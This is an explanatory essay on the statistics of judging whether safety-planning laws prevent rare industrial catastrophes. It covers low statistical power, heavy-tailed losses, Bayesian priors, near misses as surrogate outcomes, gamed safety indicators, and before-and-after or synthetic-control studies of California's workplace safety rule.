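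Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with an exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80 per cent power, but exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50 per cent. Below 10 per cent, significant estimates also start to have the wrong sign fairly often. One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had 56 per cent girls among their first-born children, compared with 48 per cent for other parents. Earlier research suggests that real differences of this kind are usually around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19 per cent of the time.

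The calculation depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. Lakens (2025) points out in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that Gelman has since called the method mainly rhetorical and not one he would use in practice. The method gives good reason to distrust a dramatic result from a small study, but dividing a published estimate by an assumed ratio would give a false impression of accuracy.

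Evaluations of state laws can have little power to detect an effect even when the harm is common. *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018) reports simulations that tested the statistical models used to evaluate gun laws. Most models had only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a law that would change deaths by 1,000 a year if every state adopted it. Several also indicated an effect about half the time when there was none. Schell and his colleagues warn that with so little power, many significant results will show an effect in the wrong direction. This may be too pessimistic for a well-behaved model. Gelman and Carlin's method implies that, at 10 per cent power, about one in twenty significant results would do so, but that the average significant estimate would be nearly four times the true effect.

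### When one accident outweighs all the others

So far every accident has counted equally, but a law against catastrophes is meant to reduce deaths and damage. Researchers could compare average losses instead of counts, but detecting a change that way usually takes even more data.

In *Industrial Accidents*, Trujillo (2016) examined 85 accidents between 1917 and 2011 that each killed at least 20 people. The median was 40 deaths and the mean was 147. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed 3,787 people by the count he used, accounts for about 30 per cent of all the deaths. Without it, the mean would be about 104.

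A distribution like this has a heavy tail. Trujillo's fitted curve implies that the share of these accidents with at least x deaths is

$$P(X\ge x)=\left(\frac{20}{x}\right)^{0.931}$$

If the exponent were exactly 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths would be ten times as rare. Accidents that kill between 20 and 200 people would then add as much to the long-run average as those that kill between 200 and 2,000, and so would every higher band. With no upper limit on deaths, the average would be infinite. At 0.931, each band adds about 17 per cent more than the one below it. The number of people is finite, so the average is too, but it depends mostly on the worst accident that could happen, which may be far larger than any in the data. With only 85 accidents, the true exponent could also be slightly above 1, which would make the average finite even without a limit, but the observed average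 would still settle very slowly.

Trujillo's curve implies that about one in a thousand of these accidents would kill 30,000 people or more. To support this extrapolation, he refitted the curve without the ten deadliest accidents and found that it still predicted their frequency well. He stresses that the curve reflects past practice, so better safety management or keeping housing away from plants could change it.

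Other losses have similarly heavy tails. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected exponent estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses, and about 1 for a set of large fire losses. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) concludes that the costs of nuclear accidents very likely have an infinite mean, though it has too few data to determine the exponent precisely. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage from 174 accidents. They estimate an exponent of about 0.55 for accidents since 1980, and note that at this value the largest event typically causes about 45 per cent of the total damage (one minus the exponent).

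This makes average losses a very poor way to compare two groups. Suppose covered and uncovered plants are equally safe, one accident at an uncovered plant causes 45 per cent of all damage, and the remaining 55 per cent is split evenly between the two groups. The covered plants then have 27.5 per cent of the damage and the uncovered plants 72.5 per cent. The law would seem to have cut losses by 62 per cent, only because the worst accident happened at an uncovered plant.

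Researchers can avoid this by counting accidents above a fixed size, but then Bhopal counts the same as an accident that killed 20 people. They can also compare medians, or estimate the shape of the tail separately. When the mean may be infinite, Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranking losses. The very worst accidents are too rare for any of these methods to show precisely whether a law has made them less likely.

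### Adding more accidents

Pooling data across countries can shorten the wait. Ten countries with 1,000 covered and 1,000 uncovered plants each would together produce the 46 expected accidents in less than five years. But the combined result is meaningful only if the countries are similar enough. Wheatley and colleagues found that nuclear accident rates differed by up to a factor of three between regions. Suppose one region has 1 accident per 1,000 plant-years, another has 3, and each starts with half the plants. If the safer region's share grows to three-quarters, the pooled rate falls from 2 to 1.5 even though no plant has become safer.

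Comparing plants within each country first and then combining the results removes this error. But if the laws differ, such as when experts scrutinise each plan in one country and inspectors tick boxes on a form in another, the combined result is an average effect that may not apply to any particular law.

Pooling data across industries is riskier. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that hazardous industries vary widely in their substances, processes and equipment, and that oil and gas has by far the most frequent severe chemical accidents. A pooled study could therefore mostly measure what happened in oil and gas. *Operational risk assessment of chemical industries by exploiting accident databases* (2007) found that predictions for particular plants and chemicals differed from predictions for all of them combined. Researchers can estimate a separate accident rate for each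 industry while borrowing some information from the others, but they then have to decide how alike the industries are.

Another option is to count less serious accidents too. If accidents above a lower threshold are ten times as common, the 46-year study would take less than five years. This works only if the law reduces small and large accidents by similar proportions. A law that halves the number of accidents but doubles the share that become catastrophes would look effective in the broader count, yet leave the number of catastrophes unchanged. Smaller accidents are also easier to leave off the record.

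Something like this may have happened in nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which led to better simulators, risk models and emergency instructions. Among accidents that cost at least $20 million, Wheatley and colleagues found that the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Accidents per reactor also became less frequent. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, and the later period includes both Chernobyl and Fukushima. An evaluator who looked only at the number of accidents or their typical cost would have missed most of the damage. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that tighter control of complex systems may suppress small accidents but lead to occasional huge ones. The evidence for this is thin, since a handful of accidents determine the shape of the tail and plants may also have begun to report more of the smaller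 ones.

### Adding outside knowledge

Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, which describes how likely different accident rates or effects seemed beforehand. Suppose disasters happened once a decade on average before a law was passed, and an evaluator thinks it equally likely that the law halved the rate or did nothing. Ten years without a disaster are 1.65 times as likely if the law worked, which raises the probability that it worked from 50 to 62 per cent. After 30 years without one, the probability reaches 82 per cent. A sceptic who started at 10 per cent would reach only 33 per cent after those 30 years.

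This uses the information in a quiet decade, which a significance test would dismiss. Schell and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods so that policymakers see a range of possible effects instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) applies such methods to six kinds of gun law, using death rates from 1979 to 2019. But when events are rare, two people with different priors can still disagree after decades of data.

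Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior matters when no harm has been observed. In their example, none of the 167 patients given a new contrast agent for medical scans has a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent for the new agent. Priors that statisticians regard as neutral give upper limits from almost zero to about 1.8 per cent. Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on the old agent, with an average risk of 0.15 per cent and a 95 per cent chance that the risk is below 0.75 per cent. Combined with the results from the 167 patients, this prior gives an average risk of 0.022 per cent and an upper limit of 0.11 per cent.

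The new agent now seems seven times as safe as the old one. That is a surprisingly strong conclusion, because even if the two agents were equally risky, there would be about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. It comes mainly from the shape of the prior, which puts most of its weight on risks very close to zero and a little on much higher ones. A prior with the same average but less weight near zero would have changed far less. An evaluator who uses a prior to judge a safety law should therefore show how the answer changes under several reasonable priors, including a sceptic's.

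Expert estimates are another source of outside knowledge. Engineers can list the ways a plant could fail, estimate the probability of each step and calculate the chance of a disaster without waiting for one. These calculations have a poor record for the worst nuclear accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) found that the engineers' estimated probabilities fall quickly towards zero for damage above $1 billion, while actual losses follow a heavy tail with an exponent of about 0.7. According to Wheatley and colleagues, defenders of the method reply that many of the analyses cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. That would explain the gap, but the estimates would still understate the total risk.

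As with toxic releases, a constant error wouldn't distort percentage changes, but a planning mandate is likely to change the error. A firm that studies its hazards will find more ways for its plant to fail, so its estimated risk may go up while its real risk goes down.

Where no disaster has yet happened, experts also have to imagine what one would look like. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. One team writes detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters independently estimate their probability and cost, and the two groups repeat the process as they learn. Insurers already do part of this for a US government programme, which asks them to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process counters people's tendency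 to infer future risks only from past experience, but acknowledge that it can't remove the deepest uncertainty. To judge a law this way, the underwriters would have to estimate the risk both with the law and without it. The difference would depend heavily on their existing beliefs about how much good planning does, which is the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

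## Can near misses and leading indicators stand in for catastrophes?

A refinery can go decades without a major explosion, but in most years it will have small leaks, emergency shutdowns and overdue inspections. An evaluator who counted these instead of explosions could have enough data within a year or two. Some are near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Others are leading indicators, which a firm or regulator measures before any accident to gauge the risk of one. An evaluator who judges a law by either is using a surrogate outcome, a measurable substitute for the outcome that matters.

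Medical researchers have long used surrogates, sometimes with terrible results. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo. In 1989 its organisers took patients off two of the drugs because those taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

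### Prediction and substitution

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. To apply it to a planning mandate, let Z be whether the law covers a plant, S the plant's number of near misses and D a disaster. The law must affect S, S must be related to D, and

$$P(D\mid S,Z)=P(D\mid S)$$

For near misses to stand in for disasters when we evaluate a law, the law must affect disaster risk only through near misses. Once we know how many near misses a plant has, learning whether the law covers it should then not change our estimate of its disaster risk. Near misses can predict disasters without meeting this requirement, as long as plants with more near misses tend to have more disasters.

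Suppose that 30 per cent of a plant's disaster risk comes from causes that also produce near misses, such as careless handling of hoses. The other 70 per cent comes from things like corrosion inside pipes, which gives no warning until a pipe bursts. A planning law halves the first risk. But staff now spend so much time on near misses that they inspect fewer pipes, and the second risk rises by a quarter.

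| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 100 | 50 | −50% |
| Disaster risk from shared causes | 30 | 15 | −50% |
| Disaster risk from other causes | 70 | 87.5 | +25% |
| Total disaster risk | 100 | 102.5 | +2.5% |

An evaluator who looked only at near misses would call the law a great success, although it has made the plant slightly more dangerous. Near misses could be a useful predictor among plants without the law. If their pipes are all in the same condition, a plant with 200 near misses has a disaster risk of 130, and one with 50 has a risk of 85. But a plant covered by the law with 50 near misses has a risk of 102.5 rather than 85, so near misses fail as a surrogate for disaster risk when evaluating the law.

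More generally, if a share θ of the risk has causes in common with near misses, and a law cuts that part by a fraction h but raises the rest by a fraction g, total risk changes by

$$-\theta h+(1-\theta)g$$

With the figures in the table, the law increases total risk if the other risk rises by more than about 21 per cent. If 80 per cent of the risk were shared, the other risk would have to triple to cancel the benefit. Even if the law diverts no attention, halving near misses cuts total risk by only 15 per cent when 30 per cent of the risk is shared, and by 40 per cent when 80 per cent is shared.

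Prentice's criterion is very hard to check for rare disasters. An evaluator would need enough disasters at covered and uncovered plants with similar numbers of near misses, and anyone with that much data could measure the law's effect on disasters directly. Medical researchers can also compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improve a surrogate most also save the most lives. There are too few planning laws, and too few disasters under each, for such a comparison. Most researchers have therefore asked the easier question of whether minor events predict major ones. Minor events that don't predict major ones are unlikely to be good surrogates, but those that do could still mislead, as in the example.

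### Heinrich's triangle

Safety managers have long believed that minor and major accidents share their causes. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry, estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. People usually draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have concluded that if a firm reduces the accidents at the bottom, major injuries will fall in proportion.

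In *Reviewing Heinrich*, the safety consultant Manuele (2011) compared the four editions of Heinrich's book. Nobody has been able to find the original data, and Heinrich's description of them changed between editions. In the first, he wrote that the 330 accidents all had the same cause. In the second, he dropped that claim and called them similar, and in the third he added that they involved the same person. In the fourth, published 28 years after the first, he said for the first time that the figures came from more than 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those would have been accidents without an injury, which firms rarely recorded. Manuele doubts that such a database existed.

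The injuries at the top of the triangle are also much less serious than people tend to assume. Heinrich counted an injury as major if it was reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, which in practice meant almost anything that needed more than first aid. We can therefore learn very little from his figures about deaths, let alone explosions. The ratio also can't be the same for every hazard. As Manuele points out, a builder who steps backwards into an opening on the tenth floor has a lower chance of escaping unhurt than the ten in eleven that the ratio implies.

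Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show whether preventing minor accidents also prevents disasters. Almost any plant will have more near misses than disasters, including the imaginary one above, where halving near misses did no good. The argument for prevention depends on minor accidents and disasters having the same causes, and *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether they do.

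Trends in US compensation claims fit the sceptics' view. According to figures that Manuele cites, claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000 between 1999 and 2003, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. But workers can more easily leave a small injury unclaimed, so underreporting may explain part of the difference.

### The Texas City refinery

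On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). At the Board's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, chaired by James Baker. In its 2007 report, the panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions of hazardous materials. BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and wrongly took this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

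Consultants working for the panel, however, found that BP had ignored thinning pipes and let equipment tests become overdue, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*. They also found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries. In 2004 BP executives had challenged the refineries to cut another 25 per cent from their budgets, the Chemical Safety Board's chair said in EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. Slips and falls may keep declining for years at a refinery that spends less on maintenance, even as its pipes get thinner.

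Regulators had relied on injury rates too. OSHA had done only one process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, despite several fatal accidents at the refinery over 30 years. According to CBS News, the Board concluded that OSHA's national focus on workplaces with high injury rates had reduced its attention to catastrophic accidents. Effort was diverted in the same way as in the two-pathway example, but here this happened to the regulator as well as the firm.

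Managers have a financial reason to focus on ordinary injuries. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007), in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, note that a firm that prevents injuries soon pays less in compensation, while the savings from avoiding an explosion are distant and hard to see. They also mention the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, which had a catastrophic fire despite an otherwise excellent safety record.

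The Texas City refinery explosion shows that a low injury rate doesn't guarantee process safety. It can't show how often injury rates mislead, because people investigate refineries that explode much more closely than those that don't. Other refineries may have had both falling injury rates and sound pipes. Testing whether injury rates help predict explosions requires data on many plants, including those that never had a disaster.

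### Do plants with more injuries have more chemical accidents?

Elliott and colleagues matched two sets of US records for 1996 to 2000: injuries and illnesses that employers reported to OSHA, and accidents that facilities reported under EPA's Risk Management Program. That program is itself a planning mandate for places that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Of the 1,086 facilities the researchers could match, 95 had at least one chemical accident that injured someone, and 53 had one that caused a death, an evacuation, environmental damage, an order to shelter indoors or at least $100,000 of property damage.

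The raw injury rates were the opposite of what Heinrich's theory predicts. The 53 facilities that had such an accident averaged 2.62 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers, compared with 3.46 at facilities that had none. But this comparison doesn't account for differences between industries. Poultry processors have many injuries and few chemicals that could cause a disaster, while petrochemical plants have fewer injuries and far more dangerous processes.

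To allow for this, the researchers scored each facility's hazard from the chemicals it kept:

$$\text{hazard}=\sum_i \log_2\left(\frac{\text{largest amount of chemical }i\text{ on site}}{\text{reporting threshold for chemical }i}\right)$$

Each doubling of the amount of one chemical adds a point to the score. After adjustment for this score, the injury rate had no statistically significant relationship with either kind of accident. Facilities with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year seemed somewhat more likely to have a chemical accident that hurt people, but the pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The pattern was similar, and again not significant, when food plants and chemical plants were analyzed separately.

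The study doesn't support using a low injury rate as evidence of a low risk of chemical accidents. However, 53 and 95 facilities with accidents are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the two. Employers also record different shares of their injuries, which would tend to make any real relationship harder to detect. Most of the accidents were far smaller than Texas City, so the study tested whether everyday injuries predict moderately serious accidents, not catastrophes.

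### Do near misses predict deaths in mines?

Yorio and Moore had much more data, covering 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether the accidents a mine reported in one year predicted a death there in the next. At least one death occurred in 668 of the mine-years. The table shows how many times higher the odds of a death were for each extra event in the previous year.

| One more event of this kind | Odds of a death next year | Odds after adjusting for hours worked and the other kinds of event |
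|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 |
| Reportable event with no injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

The unadjusted figures seem to support Heinrich, although injuries that led to lost working days predicted deaths less well than milder ones. Most of the relationship disappears after the adjustment, largely because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. Neither 1.01 figure is statistically distinguishable from no effect. When Yorio and Moore sorted mines by total days lost to injuries, the pattern looked more like a triangle, but they chose the cut-offs after trying several.

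Events without an injury still predicted deaths after the adjustment. Each one had a small effect, but ten more would raise the odds of a death by about 22 per cent. US mines must report certain dangerous events even if nobody is hurt, including roof falls, gas ignitions, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. These have more in common with a fatal accident than a cut hand does. Manuele is generally hostile to the triangle, but also accepts that frequent accidents may help predict severe ones when they involve a lot of energy, as with heavy vehicles or electricity.

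Even this result may exaggerate the value of near misses. Nearly half of the mines dug sand and gravel, usually from open pits, where no roof can fall. The adjusted model allowed for hours worked but not for the type of mine, so roof falls may predict deaths partly because they happen in underground mines, which are dangerous for other reasons. The study also counted a year in which one miner died under a truck the same as a year with a disaster like the 2010 explosion at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia, which killed 29. It therefore tests whether near misses predict deaths in general, but it can't show whether they predict the worst disasters.

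### Indicators of process safety

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called for indicators that track process safety itself. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API) published a standard, Recommended Practice 754, which sorts these indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A leak that causes a death or a costly fire |
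| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that still exceeds a set quantity |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises above the safe limit and a relief valve opens |
| 4 | How well the plant runs its safety system | The share of critical inspections that are overdue |

These tiers form another triangle, but every layer concerns hazardous processes. An explosion is more likely to share causes with a relief valve that opens too often than with a sprained ankle. Companies use common definitions to count Tier 1 and Tier 2 events, so their counts can be compared. They mostly choose their own measures for Tiers 3 and 4, so covered and uncovered plants may have no measure in common at those levels.

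Barrier tests are among the most promising of these measures. A barrier is anything that stops a fault from becoming a disaster, such as an alarm or an emergency shut-off valve, and staff can test it without waiting for the fault. Say that a tank overfills once in ten years, the alarm fails one time in ten and the valve fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance that nothing stops the overflow is

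$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

If poor maintenance makes the valve fail one time in 20, the chance of an overflow rises to 1 in 2,000. Barrier tests can detect the higher failure rate long before an overflow happens. They also produce plenty of data. If 5 per cent of valves fail their tests at plants the law doesn't cover, and the law halves that share at the plants it covers, 1,000 tests in each group would produce about 50 failures at the uncovered plants and 25 at the covered ones. That is just enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the law's effect. Reaching the same chance with the accidents in the previous section would take decades.

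This calculation holds only if the alarm and the valve fail independently. If the valve fails only when the alarm has failed too, perhaps because both rely on the same power supply, the chance of an unstopped overflow is 1 in 1,000 a year. Testing the alarm and the valve separately would not reveal this link. Barrier tests also miss disasters that bypass the barriers, such as a pipe bursting beyond the valve.

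There is a better causal reason to use process-safety indicators than injury rates, but little published evidence that the lower tiers predict the worst releases. The Transportation Research Board committee concluded in the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* that data on precursors such as near misses may help regulators monitor the effects of their rules, but warned that the data may not track the risk of major accidents closely enough to serve as enforceable targets. Norway's unconfirmed estimate of falling offshore risk relied partly on such data.

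### When the indicator becomes a target

An indicator that predicts accidents when nobody is trying to change it can stop predicting them once managers earn bonuses for improving it. A refinery might have 200 overdue maintenance jobs, of which 180 are quick checks on minor equipment and 20 are long inspections of critical pipes that could burst. If head office demands a 90 per cent cut in the backlog, managers can comply most easily by doing the 180 quick checks and leaving the pipes uninspected. They could also cut the backlog by extending the due dates, without doing any of the work.

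Near-miss counts are especially easy to manipulate because crews can produce more reports on demand. Bhattacharya (2019), in *Hazard and Near-Miss Reporting*, studied a shipping company with more than 50 vessels that required each ship to report at least 30 hazards and two or three near misses a month. In 2017 the company raised the hazard quota to 40 and offered money to the ship that reported the most. Reported hazards rose from 222 per ship in 2015 to 971 in 2017. Near misses rose only from 28 to 32 per ship, or from 2.3 to 2.7 a month, which is almost exactly the quota. The near-miss count therefore probably reflects what the company required more than how dangerous the ships were.

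Bhattacharya then checked whether ships that reported more hazards or near misses had fewer incidents, such as injuries, spills and damage. The relationship was not significant in any of the three years, with correlations ranging from −0.18 to 0.20. Removing seven to ten outlying ships a year left only 50 in the analysis, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be significant. The excluded ships may also have been the most informative.

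Near misses may still be useful for preventing accidents when the correlation is near zero. A dangerous ship has more near misses to report, but a careful crew reports a larger share of them, and the two effects can cancel out. Managers disagree about which matters more. In a survey of 20 sites that Bhattacharya cites, managers at 11 wanted the number of near-miss reports to rise or stay level, while those at the other nine wanted it to fall or had no view.

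Incidents per ship fell by about a third over the three years, from 5.6 to 3.6, and the company believed that reporting made its ships safer. But it had also replaced eight older ships with five newer ones, and the study had no comparison fleet. Some reports seemed to have little value. In one month's log from a ship's deck department, one cadet had reported nearly 40 hazards and the senior crew none. Bhattacharya also cites research on offshore reporting systems in which workers filled their quotas with reports of spilled coffee, rotten fruit and the lack of beef for dinner.

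A planning mandate can create the same pressure even if it sets no quota, because a firm may choose indicators for its plan that it knows it can improve. Evaluators can reduce the problem by relying on measures that don't affect anyone's pay or penalties, and by having outsiders test a random sample of valves and pipes at both covered and uncovered plants.

They should also measure the work that the indicator leaves out. In the two-pathway example, the number of pipes staff inspected each year would have shown the growing danger at once, which the number of near misses could never have done.

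## What can be learned when a rule covers everyone at once?

A rule that covers a whole country or industry from a single date leaves no firms outside it for comparison. In the standard difference-in-differences regression, the indicator D now switches from 0 to 1 for every plant in the same year, so the rule's effect τ can't be separated from β, which captures whatever all plants share in that year. After the rule starts, the data reveal only the sum of the two, and for any number c

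$$\beta_t+\tau=(\beta_t-c)+(\tau+c)$$

Suppose injuries fall by 12 per cent in the year the rule starts. The rule could have caused the whole fall, or a recession could have. Injuries might even have fallen by 20 per cent without the rule, in which case the rule did harm.

Governments also tend to introduce planning requirements together with other measures. The MINER Act, a 2006 US law, required mines to have emergency response plans. It also changed how mines report accidents, set qualifications for rescue teams and led to higher fines (Gmeiner and Gmeiner, 2022, *Regulation Enforcement*).

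If a law introduces mandatory plans and extra inspections together, a before-and-after study can estimate at most their combined effect. That total includes the effect of plans alone, the effect of extra inspections alone, and the further effect of inspectors making firms follow their plans. Suppose the total is 12 fewer injuries. A country that copies the planning requirement but hires no inspectors would prevent 12 injuries if plans alone account for the whole effect, and none if it all comes from inspectors making firms follow their plans. Researchers can separate these effects only if some firms face plans or extra inspections without the other, or if the two start at different times.

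### California's rule for every employer

California has required every employer to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program (IIPP) since July 1991. A model programme on San Francisco's city website, *Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, lists eight required elements, including hazard assessment, hazard correction, accident investigation and training.

The rule applied in only one state, so other states could serve as a comparison. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND used them in the first evaluation of the rule, published in January 2012. They found no evidence that it had lowered the state's workplace death rate, according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

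The rule may still have prevented some deaths. California had more than 600 workplace deaths a year in the early 1990s, so a large fall would have been noticeable. But many were from road crashes and homicides, which a safety programme can do little to prevent. If half the deaths were of this kind, preventing a tenth of the others would cut the total by only 5 per cent. A shift of jobs into a more dangerous industry could easily hide a fall that small.

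Injuries are far more common than deaths, but California changed its workers' compensation system at almost the same time. RAND's *Compensating Permanent Workplace Injuries* describes reforms in 1989 and 1993 that limited psychiatric claims and claims filed after a worker left the job, and did more to deter fraud. Such limits can reduce recorded injuries even if the work is no safer. The reforms also raised benefits for moderate and serious disabilities, which may have encouraged some other claims.

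Dropping the years after 1993 wouldn't solve the problem. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that when the governor signed the 1993 reform, compensation costs had already been falling for a year, largely because of a weak economy and a crackdown on abuse. The years before the rule were unusual too. California's governor ended the state's own safety inspections of private employers in 1987, and Cal/OSHA, the state's safety agency, resumed them only in 1989, after a public vote.

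Evaluators have overlooked such changes before. In 1998 OSHA credited mandatory programmes with cutting injury rates by an average of 18 per cent. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (Hamideh, Blatter and colleagues, 2014) reports that critics at RAND faulted OSHA for not controlling for other causes.

### What happened after citations

Mendeloff's team also looked at workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected. Injury rates fell by an average of more than 20 per cent over the next two years at employers cited for specific failures, such as not training workers, not correcting hazards or not investigating injuries (Insurance Journal, 2012). Injuries didn't fall where inspectors cited only the lack of a written programme. The fall appeared in employers' own injury logs, but the team found no effect in workers' compensation reports.

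Even if the fall was real, it isn't the effect of the mandate, because the rule applied to every workplace in the comparison, cited or not. The comparison concerns the effect of being caught breaking the rule by an inspector, who may also fine the employer or find unguarded machines that have nothing to do with the programme. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, examine the possibility that an inspection makes managers more attentive to safety in general, including hazards that no standard covers.

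The employers also weren't chosen at random. Inspectors often visit after a serious accident, so regression to the mean could account for part of the fall. The accident itself can frighten managers into making changes before any citation arrives.

The comparison also leaves out nearly all employers. Cal/OSHA inspects roughly 8,000 to 10,000 of the state's more than 700,000 workplaces a year, and it cited the specific provisions in about 5 per cent of inspections. That is about 450 workplaces a year, too few to noticeably affect state-wide injury rates. If the mandate made California much safer, it must have done so mainly at workplaces that never received such a citation. Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* reports that the evaluators could not determine the rule's state-wide effect.

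Workplaces cited for a missing document showed no improvement afterwards, which is some evidence that paperwork alone does little. An employer can write or buy a programme without changing how anyone works. Mendeloff told Insurance Journal that the rule had to some extent become a "paper program", because inspectors often checked only for the document. That also means nobody knows what else was wrong at the cited workplaces. Some may have been fairly safe without a written programme, and so had little room to improve.

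A similar pattern appeared in Pennsylvania, which certifies workplace safety committees. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that injury rates fell no faster at participating firms than at others, but fell faster at participants that complied well than at those that complied poorly. They thought the programme probably prevented injuries where firms carried it out. That is plausible, but the firms that complied well may also have had managers who were already improving safety.

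### Projecting the old trend

An interrupted time series uses the same place's past as its comparison. The researcher fits a trend to the years before the rule and asks whether the outcome then jumps or changes direction:

$$Y_t=a+bt+cD_t+d(t-T)D_t+\varepsilon_t$$

T is the rule's start date, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. c is the jump at the start, and d is the change in slope. The method assumes the old trend would have continued without the rule and that nothing else changed the outcome at about the same time.

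Suppose injuries fall by 2 a year and reach 92 in year 5. A planning rule starts in year 6, and the table compares the next three years with the projected trend.

| Year | Projected without the rule | Recorded | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90 | 87 | −3 |
| 7 | 88 | 83 | −5 |
| 8 | 86 | 79 | −7 |

The apparent growth in the rule's benefit could be due to another policy change. Suppose a cut in compensation benefits at the start of year 8 reduced recorded injuries by 5 per cent. Without that cut, employers would have recorded about 83 injuries that year, and the estimated effect would be −3 instead of −7. In California, only about two years separated the planning rule from the 1993 reform, and a recession was under way. Planning mandates are especially hard to study this way because firms phase in their plans, and a gradual change is easier to confuse with other trends than a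 sudden jump.

The outcome measured must also be one the rule could change. Gmeiner and Gmeiner found no sudden change in the level or trend of mine accidents after the MINER Act. They had expected none, since an emergency response plan deals with what happens after an accident. A better test would be whether fewer miners died per accident.

### Building a comparison from other states

For a rule in a single state, researchers can use a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states whose past resembles the adopter's. They choose weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so that the mix matches the adopting state as closely as possible before the rule. The estimated effect in a later year is

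$$Y_{\text{adopter},t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}$$

Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used this method in 2010 to study a 1988 California law that raised the cigarette tax and funded anti-smoking programmes. They built a synthetic California mostly from Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the synthetic state predicted. The researchers then repeated the analysis for each of 38 other states, as if that state had passed the law. After adjusting for how closely each state's synthetic version had matched it before 1988, California had the largest gap. The study estimated the combined effect of the tax and the programmes, so it can't show how much either achieved.

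The synthetic control method assumes that, without the rule, the weighted average of other states would have continued to track the adopting state. A close match over many years makes this more believable, but it can't correct for a later shock that hits only the adopting state. A synthetic control for California's injury rate could match perfectly until 1991, and the estimated effect of the planning rule could still include the effect of the 1993 compensation reform. Deaths would be a better outcome to measure. A federal rule leaves no uncovered states from which to build the comparison.

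### Size thresholds

Some universal rules exempt small firms or require less of them. If a rule applies only to firms with at least 20 workers, a researcher can compare firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which is called a regression discontinuity design. The comparison is valid only if nothing else relevant to safety changes abruptly at the cutoff and firms don't choose which side they are on. The second condition fails if a firm with 19 workers avoids hiring another to escape the rule. In 1993 California reduced the documentation it requires from businesses with fewer than 20 employees, so a comparison at that size would mostly estimate the effect of extra paperwork.

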